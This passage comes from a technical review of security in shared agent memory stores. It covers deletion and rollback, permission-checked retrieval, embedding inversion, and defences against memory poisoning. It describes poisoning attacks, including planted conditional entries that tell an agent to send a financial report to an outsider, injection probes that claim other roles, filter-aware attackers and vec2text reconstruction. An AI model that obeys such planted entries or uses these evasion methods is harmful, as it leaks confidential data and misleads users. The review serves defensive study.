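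Graphiti's normal saving process kept only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. The unsafe rate with the filter on was lower, at 8% to 13%. A system that deliberately logs every decision would be closer to the higher figures.

A second agent was also a poor check on the first. Shen and colleagues had a reviewer search the same store with its own question, without seeing the first agent's proposal. With no filter, the reviewer chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent had done so. When the first agent's decision wasn't saved, this fell only to 81.7%, because both agents retrieved the same withdrawn policy. Filtering every agent's reads eliminated unsafe actions in this test. A firm that filters its assistant's reads but not its reviewer's would lose that protection.

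### Deleting one entry and leaving four

Suppose the bicycle-hire firm finds and deletes the mechanic's guess. By then, the store also contains the summary, the answer to Jonas and the maintenance plan, and the firm's second branch has copied the summary into its own store.

| Entry | Made from |
|---|---|
| Mechanic's guess | A conversation |
| Weekly summary | Mechanic's guess and two correct entries |
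| Answer to Jonas | Weekly summary |
| Maintenance plan | Weekly summary and answer to Jonas |
| Copy at the second branch | Weekly summary |

Deleting the guess leaves the four entries derived from it. If the firm also deletes everything made directly from the guess, it removes only the summary, and three entries remain. To remove them all, it has to keep following the links until it finds no more entries. A staff vote to remove the guess would also leave the other four in place.

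*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) therefore treats a deletion as correct only if the system removes a message and everything a model derived from it. The summary also contains two correct facts, which the firm will want to keep. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a method that withdraws every summary that drew on a deleted source and rebuilds it from the remaining sources.

Removing a bad entry's descendants, the entries derived from it, seems to help. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents learned new skills from earlier ones. Deleting only the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also deleting all their descendants recovered more, but not all of it. This required perfect knowledge of which skills were descendants, which a real system is unlikely to have. For example, if a user reads a wrong answer and later types it in as a fact,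 no automatic record connects this descendant to the original.

### What a rollback needs

A rollback returns a store to an earlier, sound state. The simplest kind restores a complete saved copy, called a snapshot. If the mechanic's guess entered the store on 2 March and the firm noticed it on 20 March, restoring the snapshot from 1 March would remove the guess and its descendants from that store. But if 200 contributors each added five entries a day, it would also remove about 18,000 other entries.

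A snapshot can also bring back things that the firm had good reason to remove. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback by the condition:

L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀))

Here M_t is the store now, M_t₀ is the store at the earlier time t₀, and L is the part that serves live requests. P_t applies today's deletions and access rules to the old version. If an employee had a private note deleted on 10 March, restoring the snapshot from 1 March must not make the note available again.

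To remove only the guess and its descendants, the firm needs more detailed records:

- an identifier for each version of each entry, with the time and the person or model that wrote it
- the exact versions of other entries that went into it
- every store that received a copy
- the answers and actions that relied on it

These records help the firm find entries derived from a bad one, but they don't establish what is true. When Chen and colleagues labelled entries by origin, the labels changed the outcome only when they correlated with the truth. A separate use of provenance is to limit what an entry is allowed to cause.

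Recording every possible source can instead cause too many memories to be deleted. The system in *Forget the Lineage* counts everything the model could see while writing as a source. Lin and colleagues report that forgetting 1% of dialogue turns erased 3.8% of derived memories when the model worked from four turns at a time, but 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. The smaller figure is about what one would expect, since if each turn has a 1% chance of deletion, a memory made from four turns has a 1 − 0.99⁴ chance of losing at least one, or about 3.9%. By the same calculation, a loss of 73% corresponds to memories that each depend on about 130 turns.

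Answers got worse as a result. The F1 score, which measures how well the words of an answer match a reference answer, fell from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn memories and from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries. These scores were measured before the system rebuilt any memories, so rebuilding may recover some of the loss. Even so, a store whose entries each draw on a few sources is much easier to repair.

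### Copies, caches and indexes

Even when the firm knows which entries to delete, parts of them may survive elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* notes that deletion usually changes one representation of an entry and leaves the others unchanged. Some systems only lower the rank of old entries, so the right query can still retrieve them. *Forget the Lineage* reports that deleted text can remain in unused parts of a database, in index files and in backups. It also reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

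A leftover copy does harm only if something can read it. A backup in a locked archive won't change today's answers, but restoring it might. A search index that lags behind the store is a more immediate problem. If the firm deletes the summary at noon but doesn't rebuild its keyword index until midnight, and that index holds its own copy of the text, keyword searches can return the summary for another twelve hours. A cached answer, saved to avoid running the model again, can last even longer. A running agent may also have the summary in its prompt or current plan, and deleting it from the store won't remove it from either.

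Imports can undo a deletion. If the second branch sends its entries back each night, its copy of the summary will return to the first store unless the firm keeps a list of withdrawn items and checks imports against it. A reworded copy could still get through if the check matches only exact text.

The firm therefore needs to test a deletion by asking questions, including indirect ones, through every route a reader or agent can use. *MemCut* (2026) found that facts a reader could reconstruct by linking several entries remained the most recoverable kind after deletion in 12 of 16 test configurations. In the bicycle-hire store, if one entry said a bike's brakes were checked last May and another said the next check is due this May, the two would still imply a yearly interval, even if no entry stated it.

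Repairing the store also doesn't fix the bikes that have already gone out with worn brake pads because of the maintenance plan. The mechanics can find them only if the firm kept a record of which schedules relied on that plan.

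## How can a shared store reveal one user's information to another?

A shared store can reveal one user's information to another if the system retrieves the most relevant text without checking who is asking. An ordinary question can then expose another user's entry, even without an attacker. This failure occurs at the trust boundary between store and reader, and it can do harm even when every entry in the store is true.

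### Why similarity search ignores permissions

Embeddings don't record who may read an entry, so cosine similarity can't take permissions into account. Keyword search doesn't account for them either. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) therefore adds a permission check to the search, much like Lin and colleagues' principal-scoped retrieval. The search leaves out any document that fails this check, however relevant it is.

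Suppose Jonas asks the bicycle-hire assistant what the workshop cost in April, and k = 2:

| Entry | Score | May Jonas read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics' pay for April | 0.95 | No |
| Proposed pay rises in the workshop | 0.91 | No |
| Total for spare parts in April | 0.84 | Yes |
| Workshop budget for April | 0.79 | Yes |

Without a permission check, both pay entries go into the prompt. If the system filters before the search, it ranks only the last two entries and returns both. If it filters after the search, it finds the two pay entries, removes them and returns nothing. Fetching four entries and then filtering would work here, but not if the store held a hundred pay entries that all scored above 0.84.

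Both kinds of filter keep the pay entries from Jonas, but filtering after the search can make the store useless to him. Arceo and Narsing tested this on a database that can't filter during a search, so the system fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones. They measured recall, the share of the relevant chunks that reached the top five. It was 100% in a store of 100 chunks, 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. They report that databases that filter during the search keep recall at 100% at all three sizes. Real teams often write about different subjects, so they would probably miss fewer relevant chunks than this test suggests, but filtering during the search is clearly better where the database supports it.

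The check must also cover every other way of reading an entry. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) mentions a memory service shared by several tenants, which are customers, teams or departments whose data should stay separate. The service's makers found that requesting an entry by its identifier could bypass the limits between groups within a tenant.

Someone other than the person asking may also read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts replies to emails. If the firm's owner uses it to answer a customer, the system has to check both people's permissions, because the owner is allowed to see the pay entries but the customer isn't.

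### Asking the model to withhold

A system can instead give the model everything it retrieves, tell it who is asking and what the access rules are, and rely on it to withhold what that person may not see. This is tempting because one passage often mixes permitted and forbidden facts. For example, a patient's relative may need the time of an appointment but have no right to the test results mentioned beside it.

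*GateMem* (2026) tests this with 91 long simulated histories from medical, office, education and household settings. Several people add to each history, and the model later receives questions from a named person along with the access rules. The table shows results for GPT-5.4. The first figure in each cell is the failure rate on requests that the system should have refused or answered only in part, and the second is the share of legitimate requests that it answered fully.

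| What the model receives | Medical | Office | Education | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 10.4%, 91.4% | 33.9%, 89.6% | 12.8%, 85.6% | 16.8%, 73.4% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 25.0%, 64.8% | 29.8%, 74.0% | 12.8%, 32.8% | 19.0%, 51.1% |
| Retrieval that uses the access rules | 10.9%, 37.1% | 19.9%, 76.0% | 9.4%, 22.2% | 14.7%, 39.1% |

Adding the access rules to retrieval reduced failures in all four settings, but in three of them it also made the assistant much less useful to people with a right to know. The failure rates somewhat overstate disclosure because they include replies of the wrong type, such as claiming to have no memory of the matter when the test expected a refusal.

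A system can appear to withhold private information and still reveal it. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. Two memory systems labelled their replies as redacted, but one linked the patient to the infection chart and the other to the dermatology chart.

For confidential material, Arceo and Narsing's assumption that a model may leak anything in its prompt seems right, although newer models may withhold information more reliably than GPT-5.4. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) reports that some attackers keep prompting a model until it reveals the text it has retrieved. It also cites an attack that infers whether a particular document is in the store from the answers to 30 ordinary questions. A model can't repeat a passage it never received, which is a good reason to enforce access limits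 in software first, as Microsoft advises. The model's judgement is then useful as an extra check on passages that mix permitted and forbidden facts.

### A test with three tenants

In May 2026 Arceo and Narsing presented a direct test of permission checks. They created three artificial tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. The documents overlapped in subject so that one tenant's question could match another's files.

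The experiment tested four configurations, with the permission check either on or off and the program that coordinates searches, tools and model calls running either on the user's side (the client) or on the server. Each configuration received 300 authorised queries, 300 cross-tenant probes and 90 prompt-injection probes. In the cross-tenant probes, a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. The injection probes used tricks such as claiming a different role or asking for debugging access. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned at least one forbidden chunk, whether or not the model repeated it.

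| Coordination | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) |
| Client | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | Off | At least 98% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) |
| Server | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |

Leakage depended almost entirely on whether the check was on, and where coordination took place made little difference. With the check off, a user could get another user's information just by asking for it. The injection wording doesn't seem to have helped the attacker, since plain requests leaked information more often.

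Coordination on the server matters if someone tampers with the client, because a modified client could skip the checked search and call an unchecked one. A server can enforce the check on every request. Arceo and Narsing didn't test a tampered client, but the argument is sound as long as the server offers no unchecked route. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, and coordination on the server added about three seconds to a complete answer.

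These results are better read as a check that the software works than as an estimate of how often a company would leak data. Without a filter, a probe for engineering documents will nearly always find some. Adding a filter will nearly always prevent this if every document has a correct owner label and the system correctly identifies the user. The test met both conditions, using a simple stand-in for a company login system. In a real company, a mislabeled folder or an outdated group membership could defeat the same filter. Arceo and Narsing say that companies in several industries use the framework, but report no leakage figures from them.

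They also exclude attacks that infer data from timing or caches. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers recovered large portions of other users' queries from a service with several tenants, and notes that such leaks can occur without an explicit bug. It recommends that every component, including the cache, check which tenant a request belongs to.

### How a saved answer exposes a protected file

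Automatic storage creates a leak that the three-tenant test didn't cover. Suppose the firm's owner plans to close the harbour branch on 30 June and keeps the plan in a confidential file. Mira is allowed to read it because she has to cancel the branch's insurance.

1. Mira asks which insurance policies she should end this summer.
2. The agent checks her permission, reads the file and replies that the harbour branch's policy can end on 30 June, when the branch closes.
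3. The system saves her question and the answer in the common store.
4. Jonas asks how many bikes the harbour branch will need in July.
5. His agent retrieves Mira's saved answer and tells him that the branch will have closed.

The file's protection worked throughout. Jonas never opened the file, and its access log lists only Mira. But the answer is a new entry in the store, and nobody applied the file's restrictions to it. Mira's question could also have leaked the plan if she had mentioned the closure in it.

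A shared store can reveal one user's methods to another, as well as facts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that learns one scientist's preferred settings for crystallography experiments and saves them in a research group's shared notes. A colleague who later asks what the group is doing could learn about unpublished work.

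One remedy is to make each new entry inherit the restrictions of everything that went into it. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a system for managing agents' memory, derived memory may be used only where all its inputs may be used. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, apply the same idea to a store shared by several agents. If entry d comes from sources s₁ to sₙ, then:

scope(d) = scope(s₁) ∩ … ∩ scope(sₙ)

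An entry's scope is the set of people or agents who may see it, and ∩ keeps only those who are in every set. If the owner and Mira may read the closure plan and all staff may read the insurance list, only the owner and Mira may read an answer based on both.

The strict inheritance rule can make a store much less useful, because each additional source can only shrink a summary's audience. If Jonas has a 95% chance of being allowed to read each source, independently of the others, he has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of being allowed to read a summary of 20 sources. The rule also forbids some summaries that people make specifically to share. For example, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that a project manager's agent should see summaries of a developer's work but not the underlying code. Under the rule, the manager couldn't see those summaries either.

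The usual answer in computer security is declassification, a deliberate decision to release something derived from restricted material. The firm's owner could approve an entry that reads "Send no bikes to the harbour branch in July" and leaves out the reason. Jonas might still guess the reason, so whoever approves the release has to consider what readers can infer from the entry. Approval takes time that automatic storage was meant to save, but only entries that draw on restricted sources need it.

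### Collaborative Memory

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best-developed proposal for sharing under changing permissions. Each user has a private tier that nobody else can read, and a shared tier holds entries that may help others. When an agent finishes a task, a model turns the exchange into entries and can remove names or sensitive details before saving them.

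Each entry has a permanent record of who contributed it, when, which agents took part and which resources they used. A resource is a document collection, database or tool. The system also keeps two sets of permissions that can change at any time, one linking users to the agents they may use and the other linking agents to resources. When agent a serves user u at time t, the entries available are:

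M(u, a, t) = {m ∈ M : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}

A(m) is the set of agents that helped make entry m, and R(m) is the set of resources used to make it. A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may use at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may use at that time. An entry is available only if the user may now use every agent that helped make it and the current agent may now use every resource used to make it.

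If only a management agent could open the closure plan, and Mira could use that agent but Jonas couldn't, this rule would keep her saved answer from him. If he later gained access to the agent, he could retrieve the answer through it. If the owner then withdrew his access, he could no longer retrieve the answer, and no one would have to find and relabel it.

Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the system in three scenarios, using GPT-4o throughout:

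- Five users with full permissions asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of their questions overlapped, sharing reduced calls to document collections and tools by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Average accuracy stayed above 90%.
- Four business roles with different permissions worked through 200 invented project questions. Sharing again reduced calls, but there were no reference answers with which to measure accuracy.
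- Five users asked science questions while the researchers gradually granted and then withdrew permissions. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they had permission to use.

The 61% figure is good evidence that sharing saves work, but it doesn't measure confidentiality, because everyone in that scenario could see everything. In the third scenario, Rezazadeh and colleagues checked which agents and resources people used, but not whether a saved entry had revealed something to the wrong person. Nobody tried to extract another user's information in any of the three scenarios. They acknowledge that their use of language models can still lead to occasional policy breaches.

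The rule also leaves gaps. If Mira types the closure date herself, the entry may not be linked to any restricted resource, and the rule would allow it unless the model identified the date as sensitive. Another gap could open because the system saves work by letting agents answer from a saved entry without consulting the original file. If that answer is saved as a new entry without the old entry's sources, the file's restriction is lost.

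Wang, Yan and colleagues tested an adapted version of Collaborative Memory on 2,700 synthetic tasks. This version allowed 43.08% of the unauthorised reads that agents attempted, while an ordinary shared store allowed all of them and MAP-Graph allowed none. A control that checked each record's own label without tracing its sources also allowed exactly 43.08%, so a likely cause is that records didn't inherit their sources' restrictions. The comparison is only suggestive, because Wang, Yan and colleagues ran each method once and didn't reproduce the full Collaborative Memory system.

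When MAP-Graph was tested without its permission filter, task success rose slightly, from 94.96% to 96.00%, but every attempted unauthorised read succeeded. A company that measured only task success could therefore conclude that removing the filter was an improvement. MAP-Graph also has a weakness in how it handles missing labels. If a record's sources have no recorded scope, every agent on the task can read it. For confidential data, it would be safer to keep such a record private until someone labelled it.

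Another option is to have a model decide which entries are private. *AIM* (2026) combines this automatic sorting with access limits enforced in the search index. These limits depend on correct sorting, because an entry wrongly classed as shared passes every later check. *Who Remembers What?* warns that low leakage in its tests with invented users doesn't justify sharing memory without access control and a privacy review. It adds that people should consent before others benefit from their experience, and should be able to inspect and delete what the system learned from them.

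### Recovering text from stored vectors

All these checks depend on people reading the store through software that enforces them. Someone who copies the database bypasses that software. Storing only embeddings may not protect the original text, because an embedding is a list of numbers that can retain enough information to reconstruct much of it.

The best-known method, vec2text, works by repeated guessing. One model first guesses the text from the stolen embedding. The program then embeds the guess, and a second model compares the new embedding with the stolen one and revises the wording. The attacker must know which embedding model the store uses and be able to run it on other text, which anyone can do with a commercial model.

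In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained versions of vec2text for three embedding models and allowed up to five rounds of revision. They used 800 texts in each category, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
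|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Training the attack on OpenAI's embedding model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, so a small company could do it. Arceo and Narsing used the same model in their three-tenant test, so their permission checks would not have protected the text from someone who copied the vectors.

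The health-related texts were questions and requests about health, not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that common phrasings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. The results also don't show how much an attacker could reconstruct of a typical chunk, which is much longer than these texts. But many stored facts are short. "Ivo has asked for six weeks of leave for a knee operation in June" is 65 characters long, and a reconstruction with one wrong word could still reveal his operation.

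Earlier work reached higher rates. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* reports that researchers recovered 50% to 70% of a sentence's words in 2020, and that vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in 2023. The texts and attack settings differed, so the gap between 92% and 47.4% doesn't mean that newer embeddings are safer.

Simple ways of disguising embeddings don't work well. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that a system can add only a little random noise before search results get worse. If the system instead multiplies every embedding by a secret number, an attacker can undo this by rescaling each one to length 1.

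*Transform Before You Query* (2025) got better results with a more elaborate transformation. Against the vec2text attack, the transformation reduced a score for overlap between the reconstructed and original text from 77.4 out of 100 to about 18 to 22, while retrieval accuracy fell by only about 1%. This is promising, but it doesn't show how well the transformation would resist some newer attacks, which need only a few leaked pairs of text and embedding. A firm should therefore protect its embeddings as carefully as the text they came from. It should also delete both together, since someone could reconstruct a deleted entry from an embedding left in an old index.

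### Separate stores and federated search

A firm can avoid many of these problems by giving each tenant a separate store. A search in the finance store then can't return an engineering document, even if someone forgot to label it, and a thief who copies one store doesn't get the others. The tenants can still use the same language model, as long as the system never mixes their prompts. Arceo and Narsing point out that sharing models avoids running a copy of every model for every tenant. With ten tenants and three models, the firm would run three copies instead of 30.

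Like the isolated groups of 20 in the earlier calculation, separate tenants don't benefit from one another's experience. Any lesson that several tenants need, and any correction to it, has to enter each store separately. Separating tenants also doesn't protect users within the same tenant from one another. If the whole bicycle-hire firm is one tenant, Jonas can still retrieve Mira's answer about the harbour branch.

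In federated search, each group keeps its own store, and the system sends a question to several of them. Each store applies its own permissions and returns the passages the user is allowed to see. The system then combines these passages for the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists C-FedRAG and FedE4RAG among systems that use federated or isolated retrieval, and notes that such protections commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality.

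The owners keep control of their collections, but the system sends each question to every store it searches, and the question itself can be confidential. If the stores use different embedding models, their similarity scores aren't directly comparable, so the system needs another way to rank the combined results. It must also wait for the slowest store or answer without it. If each of ten stores independently responds in time for 99% of questions, all ten do so for only about 90% (0.99¹⁰).

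Federated search also protects only the stores it searches. If the firm's assistant answers Mira by combining passages from the management and insurance stores and then saves the answer in a common store, Jonas can retrieve the closure date from there.

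## Can harmful entries be detected before a model uses them?

Access checks do not stop a false entry that everyone is allowed to read, so the system has to recognise the entry as harmful. It can check the entry when saving it, or when retrieving it to answer a question, before a model reads it. A filter at storage usually examines the new entry alone. A check at retrieval can also use the question and look for disagreement among the matching entries, but it has to run again for every question.

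### Filters at storage

The benchmark in *MemPoison* has 1,227 hand-checked attack cases at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single entry contains the whole falsehood, such as a wrong address for a company's software service. At the second, the attacker divides the falsehood among several plausible entries, as in the brake-pad example. At the third, an entry has no effect until a particular task comes up. One such entry tells the agent to send an outsider a copy of the end-of-month financial report.

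The researchers tried twelve defences. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's intended response with no defence and with five of the twelve, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | One harmful entry | Harm in combination | Harm under a later condition | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check at storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
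| Model that judges each new entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Consistency, unusualness and source checks together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The other seven left 27% to 59% of attacks working. The consistency check stopped about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded at the first level, but only 56% at the second and 64% at the third. The researchers conclude that filters at storage miss many attacks at the two harder levels.

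Their figures support this better for combinations than for conditions. The judging model stopped 75% of the conditional entries that would otherwise have succeeded, about the same as for openly harmful entries (73%), but only 57% of the combinations. This is probably because a conditional entry contains the harmful action in its own text, where a careful judge can find it, while a falsehood divided among several entries may not be stated in any of them.

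To measure how entries combine, the researchers removed them from the prompt and compared the answers. For two entries i and j, the interaction is:

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Here Δᵢ is how much the answer changes when entry i is removed, Δⱼ is the change when entry j is removed, and Δᵢⱼ is the change when both are removed. Suppose a change of 1 means that a false answer becomes correct. If the false answer needs both entries, removing either or both corrects it, and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only entry i matters, Ω = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The average Ω for the second level was 0.18. A filter that checks entries when they are stored can't calculate Ω, because nobody has asked the question yet and the attacker may not have written the other entries.

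In 39% of the second-level cases, the parts of the falsehood passed the filter but the system didn't retrieve all of them. When it retrieved all of them, they changed the answer 84% of the time.

A badly set filter can do more harm than good. One of the twelve defences rejected text that a language model rated as improbable. Initially, it reduced accuracy on tasks without an attack from 94.4% to 61.3%, and 58.6% of attacks still worked. After the researchers adjusted it, accuracy was 93.2% and 30.5% of attacks worked. The combined defence in the table kept accuracy at 93.8%, but that figure doesn't measure how many useful entries the defence rejected.

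### Nine real alarms out of 209

The number of useful entries that a filter rejects depends heavily on how rare poisoning is. Suppose users add 10,000 entries, ten of which are poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned entries and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones:

Real alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Share of alarms that are real: 9 / 209 ≈ 4.3%

The filter, which detects 90% of poisoned entries, is therefore wrong about 96% of the entries it flags. Catching all ten poisoned entries would raise the share of flagged entries that are poisoned to only 4.8%. For that share to reach half, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of good entries.

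If 200 contributors add 1,000 entries a day, as in the earlier example, these 10,000 entries arrive over ten days and raise about 21 alarms a day. One person could check that many, though one of the ten poisoned entries raises no alarm. Of the flagged entries, about 22 would be good for every poisoned one, so the reviewer could easily get into the habit of approving them.

The firm could instead reject every flagged entry automatically, but that would be worthwhile only if a poisoned entry did more than about 22 times as much damage as losing a good one. A poisoned entry that changes a supplier's bank details probably would, but one about where staff may park probably wouldn't.

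### Comparing retrieved passages with one another

TriShieldRAG, the system that Mohanty and colleagues built, combines a filter at storage with two checks at retrieval. The filter scores each document separately for suspicious wording. When a question arrives, the system gives each retrieved document a trust score and drops any that score below 0.35:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

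Provenance is a rating of the source, consistency measures how many words the document shares with the other retrieved documents, and relevance is the search score. Three models from different companies then answer from the remaining documents. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and takes a final vote, so a question can need six model calls instead of one.

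The test used 100 questions from each of two sets and, for each question, the five planted passages that Zou and colleagues had released with PoisonedRAG. The system retrieved five passages at a time. The researchers tested the original attack and one by an attacker who knew how the storage filter worked. The second attack got all 500 planted passages for each question set past the filter.

| Questions | Attacker | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TriShieldRAG |
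|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Knows the filter | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Knows the filter | 86% | 85% |

The storage filter accounted for essentially all of the improvement against the original attack on Natural Questions. Once planted passages got past the filter, the other two checks gave no measurable protection, and they made results slightly worse on Natural Questions but not on HotpotQA.

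The trust score fails because planted passages support one another. Suppose a correct passage has a provenance rating of 0.5, consistency of 0.3 and relevance of 0.8, and a planted one has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Their trust scores are 0.49 and 0.615, so the planted passage ranks higher. If its provenance rating were 0.1 because it was already known to come from a bad source, its score would fall to 0.435, below that of the correct passage. The retrieval checks failed even though the experiment gave planted passages this low rating, which Mohanty and colleagues admit is unrealistic because the defence is meant to identify such passages in the first place.

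Mohanty and colleagues found that consistency began to favour planted passages once they made up 21% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. They had expected it to favour correct passages as long as planted ones were a minority. Planted passages about one false claim tend to repeat the same words, so on the first two datasets they outweighed a larger number of independently written ones. The threshold was higher on MS-MARCO, where independently written passages already resemble each other.

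With the storage filter bypassed, attack success on Natural Questions was 60% when three of the five passages were planted, 81% with four and 99% with five. The voting models agreed most when all five were planted, with average agreement of 0.96, compared with 0.94 when none were. Using models from different companies didn't make their errors independent, because they all read the same passages. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out a contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

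Even with no planted passages, the system discarded a correct document on 11 of the 100 questions, because the models had phrased the same fact differently and the program treated this as disagreement.

### Comparing the reasoning each memory leads to

Two entries can use similar words but lead an agent to do different things. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, therefore compare the reasoning that follows from each entry. For every retrieved memory, the model explains separately how that memory bears on the question. A program reduces the explanation to a chain of things and relations, such as "patient A → has record → number 12". It then keeps only the memories whose chains are close enough to the others:

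M_kept = {mᵢ ∈ M_r : D(ρᵢ, P) ≤ τ}

One defense compares the chains of reasoning that the retrieved memories each produce, and rejects any chain that differs from the rest by more than a set limit. It saves each rejected chain as a "lesson" and has the agent revise any later plan that resembles it.

The conference version of *A-MemGuard*, presented at ICML in 2026, claims to cut attack success by over 95%. That figure describes the best results at an early stage of the attack. Wei and colleagues tested the defense on EHRAgent against an attack that places records directly in memory, using two small models and two retrievers. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less at the retrieval stage, but only to between 6% and 36% in the final task, depending on the model and retriever. The final rates fell less on a set of general-knowledge questions, in one case from 48% to 43%.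 Against the MINJA attack, the defense cut success from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama-3.1-8B.

The effect on ordinary work also varied. Accuracy on EHRAgent questions without an attack fell by 11.7 percentage points in one combination and rose by 1.3 in another. Even so, three simpler defences generally did worse on both security and accuracy, so comparing the reasoning seems to work better than judging each memory alone.

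In one EHRAgent test, the final attack success rate fell from 42% when A-MemGuard compared two memories to 36% with four, 28% with six and 4% with eight. Sunil and colleagues found the opposite for an agent without this comparison. Extra memories help A-MemGuard only if most of them are not poisoned, which Wei and colleagues assume.

That assumption is weakest where a store has few entries on a subject. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against a small number of planted entries but fails once they form the consensus. When only one entry matches, there is no consensus to compare it with, and *MemForm* (2026), which adapts A-MemGuard for its own benchmark, skips the check.

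### Looking for signs of coordination

An attacker who adds several entries may leave traces in the metadata, which records who wrote each entry and when. In *MemShield* (2026), Deshmukh and Das look for retrieved entries that share writers, were added within a short time or came from the same context. A program flags the clearest cases without calling a model, a model judges the borderline ones, and the rest pass.

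The tests covered 12 attacks on 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset. The median share of attacks detected rose from 30% to 100%, with 68% fewer calls to the judging model. Most of the detection came from the metadata check. One judging model detected no attacks by itself and another detected only 31%, but with the metadata check, detection was at least 93% for both.

MemShield also limits the rate of false alarms. The method sets the judge's threshold using N examples known to be clean, and the expected false-alarm rate is at most:

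α + 1 / (N + 1) ≈ 0.082

Here α is the false-alarm rate that the operator aims for. The limit is an average, and it holds only if later clean entries resemble the examples. For an assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day, the limit would allow up to about 82 false alarms a day, and these might fall mainly on certain teams. For example, if four mechanics all record what they learned at a training day, their entries share a time and a context for an innocent reason. Metadata also helps little against a single planted entry, because there are no other entries for it to be coordinated with.

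### What SMSR guarantees

None of these methods limits how often an attack can succeed. Sharma derives such a limit for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval (SMSR), which has two parts. When the agent saves an entry, a server uses a secret key to compute a code from the entry's text, session and time. At retrieval, the system ignores entries without a valid code. In tests on 15 questions about an invented company's policies, this cut the success rate of entries inserted directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. It doesn't stop a malicious user whose entries the agent saves in the normal way, because the server gives those entries valid codes too.

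The second part deals with such users by sampling. The system retrieves the 20 best matches, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A judging model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 matches is malicious, a sample of five leaves it out with probability:

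C(19, 5) / C(20, 5) = 15 / 20 = 0.75

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each sample therefore includes the malicious entry with probability 0.25. Assume the worst, that the model always obeys the entry when it appears. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five samples is:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

This limit, which Sharma calls the certificate, is therefore 10.4%. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. SMSR reduced the success rate of an attack like MINJA from 65.3% to 5.3%.

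The limit rises quickly with more malicious entries. It is 40% when two of the 20 matches are malicious and 68% when three are. To keep it below 10%, the system would have to retrieve 39 matches for two malicious entries and 57 for three. A small store doesn't have that many entries. In a store of 11 entries, one of them malicious, the limit was 41.5% and the measured rate was 37.8%.

The operator therefore has to know roughly how many malicious entries could match a question. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and removing near-duplicates. But an attacker with several accounts gets several allowances, and a model that summarises a malicious entry can create a second one. The certificate also depends on the judge labelling answers correctly, and its limit covers only outright majorities. Two malicious labels out of five can still tie for the most common, in which case a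 system should return no answer.

The guarantee covers only an agent's answers, not other things it might do while producing them. If the agent can send emails while it works on each sample, a single bad sample could lead it to send one before the vote. SMSR also doesn't prevent information leaks.

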